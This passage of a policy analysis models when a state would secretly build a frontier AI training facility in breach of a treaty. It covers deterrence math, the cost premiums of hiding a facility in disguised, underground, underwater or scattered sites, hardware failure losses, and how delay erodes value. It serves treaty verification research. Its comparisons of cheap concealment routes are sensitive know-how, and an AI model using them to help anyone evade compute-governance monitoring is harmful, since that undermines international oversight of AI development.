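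Cryptographers can prove their deterrence factor mathematically, but treaty monitors have to estimate theirs and may also struggle to prove a violation to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that an honest party who detects cheating receives a certificate that proves it to outsiders, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that the fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would then make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating.

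For a hidden facility, proof of this kind would work by raising L. In the first example, tripling the penalty to $300 billion would deter a state that valued the facility at $128 billion even if p fell from 0.5 to about 0.27. But a satellite image of an unexplained warehouse is much weaker evidence than a certificate, and governments that doubted it could refuse to join sanctions.

### Leaders who do not weigh the odds this way

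Becker's approach requires only that offenders respond to gains and losses, which most governments probably do. It doesn't require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. But a leader's gains and losses may differ from the country's. Sanctions fall mainly on the population, while a successful secret project could strengthen the leader's position. If a leader counted only a quarter of the $100 billion penalty, the break-even value in the first example would drop from $128 billion to $53 billion. A leader who expected exposure to end in a coup might count the penalty several times over.

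The rule is of little use when a government believes its survival depends on the project. V is then so large that no plausible premium would deter it, and p would have to be close to 1 to do so. Denying such a government the chips would be more likely to work than trying to deter it.

### Fear that the other side is cheating

A state that complies could lose if its rival does not, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the state sees a 30% chance that its rival has a hidden facility, and thinks that having none of its own to match it would cost $200 billion. If its own facility would prevent that loss as long as it stayed secret, the facility is worth an extra $60 billion as insurance (30% of $200 billion). The other gains needed to justify building it then fall from $128 billion to $68 billion. These figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning could lead two governments to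 cheat even though both would prefer to comply.

In Gan's model, too, racing by both sides remains an equilibrium even where monitoring is good enough to support a pause, meaning that neither side gains by stopping alone. Better monitoring helps by raising the chance of catching a violator and by reassuring a state that its rival is complying.

Whether hiding a facility pays also depends on how quickly a rival can respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which states keep their AI hardware and verify how it is used. Either side could quickly abandon such an agreement, but the other could do the same once it detected a violation, which would make it hard for the first to build a large lead. In the break-even rule, a rival that can restart at once therefore reduces V. Restarting is also a more believable response than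 a military strike, because the rival would be protecting its own position.

Fear of the technology itself pulls the other way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out when the leading country would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to racing alone. Measuring everything against a safe victory worth 1, the leader prefers the moratorium if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × P − 1.

Here C is the harm from a catastrophe, W is what a country loses by coming second, and s is the chance that racing to victory ends safely. P is the leader's chance of losing if both sides follow the same policy, and B measures how much racing alone improves the leader's odds. For example, a leader with even odds (P = 0.5) and W = 1 might be able to raise its chance of winning to 73% by racing alone (B = 1). If victory were 90% safe (s = 0.9), this leader would prefer the moratorium only if a catastrophe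 were at least 2.2 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If victory were 50% safe, it would prefer the moratorium however small it thought C was.

The model doesn't include secret facilities or inspectors, but the same fear affects V. A government that thought its hidden project might escape its control should count that danger against what it hopes to gain. It would then value the same computers less than a government that dismissed the danger.

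False accusations also weaken deterrence. In Avenhaus and Krieger's models, a false alarm leaves both the inspectors and the party they accuse worse off. If an innocent state had a 10% chance of an accusation that would cost it $50 billion, its expected cost of complying would be $5 billion. That would lower the break-even value of cheating in the first example from $128 billion to $118 billion. Monitors who respond to every ambiguous signal may raise p, but they also reduce the benefit of complying.

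### Values that nobody can price

The rule's most serious weakness is that V and L have no market price. L depends partly on what other governments would do, and they may not have decided. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* leaves the questions of how to respond to a violation, and how to keep the response proportionate, to future research. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Avenhaus and Krieger say that in many applications the gains and losses can be estimated "only very roughly or not at all".

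In the spent-fuel example, the best schedule of visits doesn't depend on how much the operator stands to gain or lose. Inspectors can therefore follow it without knowing either amount, but they won't know whether it is enough to deter the operator.

Deterrence in that example also depends only on the ratio of sanction to gain. The same is roughly true of hidden facilities when construction is cheap compared with the stakes, because the probability of discovery needed to deter is then close to V / (V + L). If discovery would be four times as bad for the state as success would be good, a one-in-five chance of discovery is enough. If it would be only a quarter as bad, the chance must be four in five. An analyst can compare L with V without putting a dollar figure on either.

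The comparison will still differ from one state to another. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs nuclear inspections, over whether the same required probability of detection could apply to states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said of the administrators who wanted a single probability, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem." A treaty on AI would face the same objection. A 50% chance of discovery might be more than enough to deter a state with large export markets to lose, but far too low to deter one already under heavy sanctions.

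## What hiding adds to the cost of building and running a facility

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much more a hidden frontier facility costs. Teague and colleagues come closest in their study of underwater sites. They expect "large cost and schedule penalties" but put no figure on either, and they don't price the easier sites on land. An estimate therefore has to start from what builders charge for ordinary data centres and how often machines fail in open ones.

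### Housing and lost work

Concealment can raise costs in two ways. It can make the housing (the building, cooling and power supply) more expensive, or it can reduce the useful work that the same chips do. In the earlier illustration of a $7 billion facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the computing equipment costs $5 billion and the housing $2 billion. Suppose the housing costs b times as much when hidden, and the hidden machines do a share u of the work they would do in the open. Then the premium, m, follows from

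1 + m = (0.71 + 0.29b) / u.

Doubling the cost of the housing (b = 2) gives a premium of only 29%. Halving the useful work (u = 0.5) gives a premium of 100%, because the owner needs two of everything to get the same result. The owner could instead accept a slower run.

These weights depend on the site's power needs, which are 100 MW in the illustration. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 MW alone, and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. At 150 MW and the same $20 million per megawatt, the housing would cost $3 billion, and doubling that cost would add 38% to the total.

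Even if hiding tripled the price of electricity, a 100 MW site's power bill would rise by only about $140 million a year, or 2% of the facility's cost.

### Disguised industrial buildings

Hiding a data centre inside an ordinary industrial building probably adds the least cost, because the facility differs least from an open one. It can use the same servers, network and standard construction methods. Technicians can reach and replace broken machines, so the chips should do about as much useful work as they would in an open one. Teague and colleagues add that the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments. The owner would not need a special fleet or unusual contractors.

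The building is a fairly small part of the cost. According to the property company JLL, cited in *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a data centre's shell (its structure and basic site infrastructure) cost $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2020. JLL forecast $11.3 million for 2026. At that price, the shell of a 100 MW site would cost about $1.1 billion. If disguising the shell doubled its cost, the $7 billion facility would become about 16% more expensive.

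JLL also says that fitting out a building for AI can add up to $25 million per megawatt. At that upper limit, the housing would cost $3.6 billion and the whole facility $8.6 billion, so doubling the cost of every part of the housing would add 42% to the total. That estimate is probably too high, since the fit-out figure may include some of the computing equipment, and disguising the facility would not double the price of a transformer or a pump.

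Cooling a hidden facility could cost more if the owner could not use the large outdoor chillers of an open site. Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, finds that liquid-cooled data centres in the United States cost 7% to 10% more to build than similar air-cooled ones. Owners of open AI facilities would often pay this too, so it adds little or nothing to the cost of hiding.

A less efficient cooling system would also use more electricity. *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) compares data centres by their power usage effectiveness, the electricity a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. This ratio is 1.2 at a typical modern site run by a large cloud company and 2.0 at an old air-cooled one. If hiding the facility raised its ratio from 1.2 to 2.0, the owner would pay about $56 million more a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than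 1% of the facility's cost, although the site would also need a larger power supply.

None of these construction prices include the cost of secrecy. The owner would have to vet staff and guard the site, and could not invite every qualified contractor to bid. For illustration, a thousand additional people at $200,000 a year each would cost $200 million a year, or about 3% of the facility's cost. A state with a large security service might already employ many of them.

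All this suggests that disguising a single building would add between zero and about 30% to the cost. The upper figure assumes that everything except the computing equipment costs twice as much.

### Underground sites

Companies already run data centres underground for commercial reasons. Data Center Dynamics lists one in Norway's Lefdal Mine and another in an abandoned limestone excavation in Springfield, Missouri, which its owner is expanding. Their operators claim advantages in cooling and resilience. But both sites use existing excavations, and a state without a suitable mine would have to excavate the space itself.

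The Swiss company Eccus proposes to build small data centres in new caverns 30 metres below ground, using the same methods as road and railway tunnels. According to Data Center Dynamics, Eccus quotes a price of €500 ($526) per cubic metre, including power and fire prevention systems, and each cavern would suit a data centre of about 2 MW.

Eccus's partner APL, a French engineering company, says underground data centers can be up to 20% cheaper than building above ground. Realty Plus, a property trade publication, says the saving is 10% to 20% once the cost of land is included. That saving is plausible under a crowded city, but it would be much smaller in a remote area where land is cheap. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* warns that a new underground site can cost more than one on the surface, particularly without an existing cavern, because the builder has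 to drill and then make a shell that can withstand the pressure of the ground.

Even so, digging looks affordable compared with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 square metres. Suppose the halls are 10 metres high and the tunnels and plant rooms double the volume, to 400,000 cubic metres. At Eccus's price, the excavation would cost about $210 million, or 3% of the facility's cost. These dimensions are illustrative, and the price is a builder's own figure for something much smaller. If the real price were ten times higher, the excavation would add $2.1 billion, or 30%, to the facility's cost.

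Removing the heat would be harder than the Eccus design suggests. APL says a 2,000-square-metre site could supply 22 gigawatt-hours of heat a year to the buildings above, an average of 2.5 MW. AI chips filling the same floor area would give off about four times as much. The surrounding soil may be a useful heat sink for a small cloud data centre, but a frontier facility would soon produce more heat than the soil could absorb.

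I estimate roughly that the rock around an underground 100 MW facility would absorb about 1% of its heat over 90 days. This assumes that the halls expose 60,000 square metres of ordinary rock and that the owner lets the rock's surface warm by 20 degrees Celsius. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the layer nearest the halls would warm while most of the mountain stayed cold. Moving air or water would have to carry away the other 99% of the heat.

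Removing this much heat is routine at the surface, but a long route through rock needs shafts, pipes and more pumping. A conventional site with cooling towers uses 1.8 to 2.5 litres of fresh water per kilowatt-hour, according to Chin and colleagues, so a 100 MW load would use between 4 and 6 million litres a day. An owner could choose a system that uses less water, but would then need more equipment or another place to send the heat. Eccus says its caverns would have ventilation, but its price is for a cavern of about 2 MW, so it gives little idea of what ventilating or cooling 100 MW would cost.

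Armed forces may eventually produce better cost figures because, unlike commercial owners, they have a reason to bury computers. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reported in October that two American companies were working on underground AI computing for the US military, to protect the equipment from attack. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling rig, and Armada makes data centres in transportable modules. Armada's largest module is 10 MW, so ten would match the facility in the illustration. The companies have given no costs.

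Once an underground site is running, its owner should lose little computation, since technicians can reach the hardware. If u stays near 1 and the housing costs one to three times the normal amount, the premium is between zero and about 60%. The upper end is a guess, but it allows for excavation at ten times Eccus's price and an expensive cooling system. Tunnelling also takes time, and the delay could be a greater burden than the added cost.

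### Underwater sites

Putting a facility under water makes it easy to cool but very difficult to repair. The best evidence comes from Project Natick, in which Microsoft kept a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. The cylinder was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, about the size of a shipping container. It held 864 servers in 12 racks and used 240 kilowatts. It was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air, and seawater carried away the heat. Microsoft designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance.

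#### Cooling and power

Natick's cooling was very efficient. Teague and colleagues report that cooling used only 3% of the facility's power in an earlier trial off California, and Microsoft reports a power usage effectiveness of 1.07 for that trial. Chin and colleagues put the 2023 average for all data centres at about 1.58, but Google's sites averaged 1.09 in 2025. For a 100 MW computing load at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Natick's figure would save about $36 million a year compared with the average data centre and less than $2 million compared with Google's. Either saving is tiny compared with the $5 billion cost of the computing equipment.

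Power is not a serious obstacle either. Teague and colleagues point out that submarine cables already carry gigawatts, several times the 150 to 200 MW they expect a frontier cluster to need. Chin and colleagues add that alternating current becomes impractical in submarine cables longer than about 50 kilometres, so a more distant site would need direct-current equipment.

#### Construction

The cost of putting the facility on the seabed is much less certain. The capsules need sealed hulls that withstand pressure and corrosion. Building them takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which Teague and colleagues count only 14 to 17 countries as able to build. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues think that laying cables, preparing the seabed and lowering the capsules are plausibly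 the largest extra cost over building on land. Building many identical capsules in factories could eventually lower the cost.

Chin and colleagues estimate that a floating data centre platform with 10 MW of capacity would cost $15 million to $25 million, which they call broadly comparable with building on land after counting expensive real estate. JLL's price for the shell of a 10 MW building on land is about $110 million, so their estimate presumably covers the platform alone. It also leaves out the submarine cable, which they describe as the main capital cost specific to working offshore. These figures don't give a usable price for a sealed facility on the seabed.

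Existing modules are also very small for a frontier cluster. A 100 MW facility would need more than 400 Natick cylinders. The Chinese company Highlander has put two commercial capsules in the sea off Hainan, each with about 400 servers, and hopes to expand to 100 capsules. Its newer installation near Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026 but is only partly submerged. Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW capsules for a frontier cluster, larger than any underwater deployment they could verify, and the owner would still need 75 to 100 of them.

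These capsules would have to work as one computer. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and that the optical links normally used for the first layer of the network reach about 50 metres. If 100 capsules stood 30 metres apart in a square grid, the grid would be about 300 metres wide. Companies on land already connect chips over longer distances, so the problem is solvable, but an underwater network would need extra engineering and more parts that could fail.

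#### What Natick's failure rate shows

Microsoft found that servers in the Orkney cylinder failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. It mainly credits the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people who might bump into things. A frontier facility could benefit from both, but the comparison involved very few failures. According to heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea*, 6 of 855 servers (0.7%) failed under water and 8 of 135 (5.9%) failed on land. BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* gives eight underwater failures, which would reduce the advantage to about sixfold. Even with six underwater failures, the data are statistically compatible with an advantage anywhere from about 3 times to about 24 times.

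Natick's servers also had no GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and did a different kind of work. Microsoft switched off the few servers that failed early. Project manager Ben Cutler said his economic model showed underwater sites at least matching land sites at a certain rate of server loss, and that Natick had done considerably better than that rate. But when a server fails in ordinary cloud computing, the owner loses only the work that server would have done, whereas one failure in a large training run can stop thousands of working chips.

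Microsoft has since given up the idea. Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, told Data Center Dynamics that she was not building subsea data centres anywhere in the world, though she said the project "worked". Teague and colleagues write that observers often blame the decision on the difficulty of servicing the hardware. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* notes that people already complain about servicing servers in tanks.

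Retrieving a capsule is possible but slow. It took a full day to lower the Orkney cylinder and another to raise it, and both operations needed unusually calm seas. At that pace, one crew would need 200 days of good weather to raise and replace 100 capsules. Subsea Cloud, an American company that wants to sell underwater data centres, claims it could retrieve one of its lighter capsules in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has independently demonstrated this at scale.

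### What is lost when nobody can make repairs

Records from open training runs give some idea of how much a sealed facility would lose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a large model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had to recover from failures more than 100 times in a run of several weeks on over 10,000 chips.

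At Meta's rate, a facility with 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, or 4,300 in 90 days. If each one permanently removed a single chip, the facility would lose about 4% of its chips over that period. If each removed a server with eight chips, the loss would be about a third, or 29% if interruptions became less frequent as the number of servers fell. These illustrative figures assume that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips.

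Because the machines fail gradually, the average loss over the run is about half the loss at the end. A facility that lost 4% of its chips by day 90 would do about 2% less work than one that lost none, and a facility that lost 29% would do about 15% less. These figures also assume that the remaining chips can keep working after the others fail.

The loss would probably lie between these two cases or below both, because an interruption often leaves the hardware usable. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and some of those may not have been permanent. Engineers can clear some failures by restarting the job on the same machines. The share was 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 chips, according to estimates cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026).

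By those estimates, a restart would not fix about 1,150 to 3,300 of the 4,300 interruptions. If each of these removed one chip, the loss after 90 days would be 1% to 3%, or 9% to 26% if each removed a whole server. These figures still include some software faults that need a code fix and would not destroy any equipment.

The same bad machine can also interrupt a run several times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 chips in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. Counting each interruption as a lost server would therefore greatly overstate the cost of removing the bad machines.

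On the other hand, a single broken part can put a whole server out of use. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the board holding a server's GPUs was a main source of crashes. IBM's engineers had to remove the server from the cluster and, in most cases, have the vendor repair or replace it. On average, about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month, and in the worst case 5% did. Without repairs, about 6% of the servers would be out of use after three months at the average rate, and about 14% at the worst-case rate.

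IBM's figures are probably the better guide to permanent losses, since they count crashed servers rather than interrupted jobs. But they exclude faults that disable a GPU without crashing the server, and they come from older A100 chips. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which the newer H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often. A loss of around 10% in three months is a reasonable working figure, though the true loss could be well above or below it.

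Longer training runs would lose more servers. On the earlier assumptions, a facility of this size would take about eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP. In that time it would lose 15% of its servers at IBM's average failure rate and about a third at the worst rate. Over two years without repairs, it would lose almost 40% even at the average rate. A lower failure rate like Natick's would reduce these losses, but Natick had too few failures, and its servers were too different, to show by how much.

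#### Losses that open facilities also suffer

Meta's more recent experience suggests that failures are a larger problem at full scale. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, or 80 a day, compared with the 47 that the Llama 3 record implies. When every chip has to stop and restart together, each recovery takes up to 10 minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful training. Their method lets most of the cluster continue while the affected part recovers, which raises that share to 80%.

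Those losses fall on open facilities too, so they do not belong in the cost premium. A hidden facility with the same software would spend about as much time restarting. Good software can greatly reduce the waiting time. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept a job on 9,600 chips doing productive work for up to 97% of three months. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days. But software can only remove a faulty server from a run, not repair it, and a hidden facility would lack the ability to put broken machines back into service.

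If 80 failures a day each removed an eight-chip server, about 44% of the chips would be gone after 90 days, and the facility would do about a quarter less work over the run. This is worse than the Llama 3 figures indicate, and unlikely, since many of the failures would not destroy anything. The resulting value of u, about 0.75, is therefore a cautious lower limit for an underwater facility over three months.

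#### Spare machines and broken links

An owner who could not make repairs could buy spares. IBM kept about 10% of its machines in reserve. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity to cope with GPU failures. In the illustrative facility, 10% more computing equipment would cost $500 million and 20% would cost $1 billion, or 7% and 14% of the total. An open facility would need some spares too, so only the extra ones count towards the premium.

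Spare chips are less useful when the network breaks. Network switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 chips. If a facility with 100,000 chips were interrupted at the Llama 3 rate, that share would mean about 230 network faults in 90 days. On land, a technician can often fix such a fault by unplugging and reconnecting a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre. The owner of an underwater facility would have to install enough duplicate links to route data around the faults.

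Teague and colleagues consider this the most severe obstacle to training under water. They point out that Natick's nitrogen would not reduce optical failures the way it reduced chip failures. A state could replace human access with spare capacity and duplicate links, but they expect even that to delay the work severely. Their argument is persuasive for a network that needs constant maintenance, but it would be weaker if connectors became much more reliable or if robots could replace them inside a sealed capsule.

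If housing for an underwater site costs two to four times as much as for an open one, and its chips do 75% to 98% as much useful work, the premium is about 30% to 150%. Both housing figures are assumptions, because nobody has published a price for such a facility, but they allow for a very expensive marine operation.

### Many separate sites

A state could also divide the chips among many smaller buildings. Each could be an ordinary structure with ordinary cooling, and technicians could reach all the machines. Each site would need its own power connection and staff, which would raise the cost of housing the chips somewhat. Using the chips less efficiently would add more to the total cost.

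Some separation is already normal, since a training cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably occupies several buildings, according to Salpekar and colleagues. In Meta's network, a message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack, so Meta keeps the most delay-sensitive exchanges inside a building. But Meta's buildings are close together and share a very fast private network, so we can learn little from its results about sites in different towns.

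*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an Epoch AI analysis of training over much greater distances. Sevilla and Troynikov concluded that it was technically feasible for companies to train one model across several large data centres when no local power grid could supply enough electricity for a single site. Their example uses 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to connect 23 data centres that together draw 10 gigawatts.

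That is good evidence that distance alone does not prevent a very large training run, but weaker evidence about hidden facilities. The 23 sites would draw an average of about 435 MW each, more than four times the draw of the whole facility in the illustration. A company could lay fast cables between a few enormous sites and spread the expense over billions of dollars' worth of chips. A state with many small sites would have less computing power at each end of every cable.

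Experiments with training methods that exchange less data suggest that slower connections between sites need not leave the chips idle. In one published training run, for a model called Covenant-72B, the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. But the same number of operations may improve the model less than it would in a single cluster, because the sites' copies of the model gradually diverge between exchanges.

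Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much across small, scattered sites as at one site. Scher and Thiergart assume a much smaller penalty, 30%, but for only 20 sites. The two figures are compatible if efficiency falls as sites become smaller and more numerous, but neither establishes how much efficiency a state would lose with 20 sites.

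The difference matters because this loss applies to the most expensive part of the facility. A 30% premium is equivalent to the chips doing 77% as much useful work, and a threefold cost is equivalent to their doing 33% as much. If the threefold figure held for the 100,000-chip example, the owner would need 300,000 chips to do the same work, and the bill would rise from $7 billion to $21 billion. Many governments could raise the extra $14 billion more easily than they could obtain the extra 200,000 chips.

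A broken machine at one site need not stop work at the others if the software lets each part recover on its own. Meta reduced its losses within a single cluster this way. People could then repair the machine and return it to service, so splitting the facility avoids most of the permanent losses of an underwater site, but it lowers efficiency for the entire run.

### The four forms compared

By these estimates, hiding a facility could add almost nothing to its cost or triple it, depending mainly on whether the chips can still work together efficiently. Under the break-even rule, that difference matters most to a state that expects little punishment if caught.

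The premiums in the table are illustrative figures for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The first three combine the assumed ranges for housing costs and useful work, and the underwater losses are based on a 90-day run. The last ranges from Scher and Thiergart's assumption to Rahman's estimate, which is for much smaller sites. All four leave out the cost of guards and vetted staff.

| Form | Construction | Power | Cooling | Maintenance | Lost computation | Illustrative premium |
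|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised industrial building | Standard methods; housing costs 1 to 2 times as much | Ordinary supply | Possibly less efficient, but the extra electricity is cheap | Normal access | Little or none | 0% to 30% |
| Underground | Excavation may be cheap beside the chips; housing costs 1 to 3 times as much | Ordinary supply or on-site generation | Air or water must carry nearly all the heat out | Good access | Little or none | 0% to 60% |
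| Underwater | Sealed hulls and marine work; housing costs 2 to 4 times as much | Proven submarine cables | Very efficient, but saves little money | Very difficult without raising a capsule | 2% to 25% over 90 days | 30% to 150% |
| Many separate sites | Ordinary buildings, with some duplication | A separate supply at each site | Ordinary at each site | Normal access, but more teams | About 23% to 67% | 30% to 200% |

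## How delay changes the calculation

The premiums above assume that a hidden facility would open on the same day as one built openly. It would probably open later, and a late facility is worth less to its owner. How much less depends on how fast everyone else is advancing, and a treaty tries to slow that pace.

### How fast open builders work

Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days, according to company figures cited by the investment firm BOND. Others had told xAI to expect 24 months. xAI used a former Electrolux factory instead of starting from bare ground. Epoch AI dates the site's first 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024 and the next 100,000 to February 2025.

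Other large sites have taken longer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW, while comparable clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15. The sites Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. An open builder might therefore finish the illustrative 100 MW facility in four to 15 months.

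### The steps that secrecy lengthens

Nobody seems to have published a schedule for a hidden facility, so the estimates below are illustrations.

At an underground site, crews would first have to excavate the 400,000 cubic metres assumed earlier, which would take 400 days at 1,000 cubic metres a day. The fit-out would follow, and Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for the interior work, the racks and the network. The two stages would take 18 months. If the owner could find trusted workers for only half the usual crew, and the fit-out took twice as long, the total would be 23 months.

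A private power supply could add to the delay, because the owner has to buy and install the generators before the chips can run. Scher and Thiergart call covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts of power "non-trivial" but feasible for a state.

Acquiring the chips may take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that even buyers who openly order tens of thousands of chips face lengthy negotiations and deliveries. A state that could secretly buy only 5,000 a month would need 20 months to collect 100,000, though it could do this while excavating the site.

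Splitting the chips among many sites can also slow training. If the owner bought no extra chips to compensate, an eight-month run would take about ten months at Scher and Thiergart's 30% premium, or about two years at Rahman's threefold cost.

A disguised industrial building avoids most of these delays. xAI quickly installed 100,000 chips in an existing factory for Colossus 1, although, unlike a state hiding its work, it could hire and buy openly. A two-year delay is plausible for a tunnelled or widely scattered site, but it looks too long for a disguised building unless the chips arrive slowly.

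### Why a late facility is worth less

Chips lose value even when unused, because newer ones do more for the same money. Rahman uses a growth rate of 1.37 times a year for computing speed per dollar. Speed per chip grows faster, at 1.6 times a year in leading AI supercomputers, according to Epoch AI research quoted in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* Teague and colleagues note that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. Chips in a sealed capsule built to stay on the seabed for three to five years would therefore fall at least two generations behind.

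Training methods improve faster than chips. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at the usual estimate of threefold improvement a year, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Rivals also spend more on computing power during a delay. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. He expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A hidden facility that matched Atlanta but opened two years later would have about a tenth of the Wisconsin site's computing power.

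The damage depends on when the delay happens. An owner who digs first and buys chips afterwards gets newer chips for the same money, but if the delay comes from having to collect chips slowly, the first ones age while the owner acquires the rest. An owner can also adopt better methods at the last minute if rivals publish them. Neither newer chips nor better methods help against rivals who have bought far more chips.

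The effect of delay also depends on what the state wants. If it wants a lead over its rivals, every month of delay matters. If it wants one particular ability, such as a model that can find flaws in an enemy's software, better methods could let a facility that opens late reach that goal with less computation than one that opens early.

### The longest useful training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to measure how quickly computing becomes outdated. It considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and can wait for better chips, but would then have less time to train.

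Suppose the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, and the run lasts L years. Delaying the start by a day increases the speed each dollar buys by a fraction g/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365L). The two effects cancel when L = 1/g. If the run is longer than that, the developer would have done better to start later.

Better methods and bigger budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates add to the first:

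T = 1/(gH + gS + gI).

T is the longest training run worth doing, in years. The three rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. Rahman uses growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for investment. Their logarithms, 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, add up to 2.67, so T is 1/2.67, or 0.375 years (about 4.5 months).

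Sevilla and colleagues estimated 6.5 months using 2022 rates. More recently, Epoch AI estimated 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2), based on hardware growth of 1.35 times and software growth of 3 times. It left out spending, reasoning that developers can probably add newly bought chips mid-run.

Rahman's spending figure may be a little high for this purpose. His hardware and spending rates together imply that the computing speed available for the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.8 a year. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest single site has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. Using 3.3 instead of 4.8 raises T to 5.2 months. The software rate is the least certain of the three, since Epoch AI's range is a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

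*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* disputes that the formula describes how developers behave. That objection matters less here, because a hidden facility falls behind faster rivals whether or not anyone plans by the formula. T is also the time it takes rivals' effective training budget to grow by a factor of about 2.7, counting all three kinds of growth.

### What a treaty does to the cost of delay

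The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips, so it would slow all three kinds of growth. The regime outlined in *The Closing Window* (2026) is based on that draft and would also restrict research on distributed training.

Suppose hardware efficiency then improved by 5% a year, software by 40% and spending by 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.41, and T would be about 2.4 years. Rahman uses slightly faster rates of 6%, 50% and 3%, based on correspondence with the draft's authors, and gets 740 days. The draft aims to stop progress in chips and methods, but he thinks a partial reduction is more realistic. If all three kinds of growth did stop, the formula would set no limit.

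The better an agreement works, the less a cheater loses by training slowly. Rahman points out that existing chips, methods and budgets would stay at the frontier for longer, so a developer could take much longer to train a leading model.

A state could also use fewer chips and train for longer. Under the assumptions of the earlier tables, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 170,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 4.5 months and about 27,000 to finish in 2.4 years. At $7 billion per 100,000 H100-equivalents, the cost of an equivalent open facility falls from about $12 billion to about $1.9 billion. But the longer run gives rivals more time to find the site.

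#### A two-year delay at both sets of rates

Suppose the hidden facility in the earlier example, which would be worth $500 billion if it opened on time, opens two years late. Suppose also that its owner bought the chips and settled the training methods at the start, and never increased the budget. The table shows how far rivals would have advanced in the meantime.

| Source of growth | Two years at unrestricted rates | Two years at restricted rates |
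|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.9 times | 1.10 times |
| Software efficiency | 9 times | 1.96 times |
| Spending | 12 times | 1.06 times |
| All three together | 207 times | 2.3 times |

The unrestricted rates could apply if the treaty bound this state but not its main rivals, or if the treaty collapsed during construction.

If the facility's value falls in proportion to its position against rivals, it would be worth only $2.4 billion at the unrestricted rates. That is less than the $7 billion an open facility costs, so the state would not build it even if concealment were free and perfect. At the restricted rates it would still be worth $218 billion, well above the break-even value of $128 billion calculated earlier for a doubled cost, even odds of discovery and a $100 billion penalty.

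With the same premium and penalty, the delay makes the monitors' job somewhat easier at the restricted rates, because the probability of discovery needed to deter the state falls from 81% to 64%.

Under the same assumptions, with a 50% chance of discovery, the project would no longer be worthwhile for the state if it were delayed by more than about six months at the unrestricted rates, or 3.3 years at the restricted rates.

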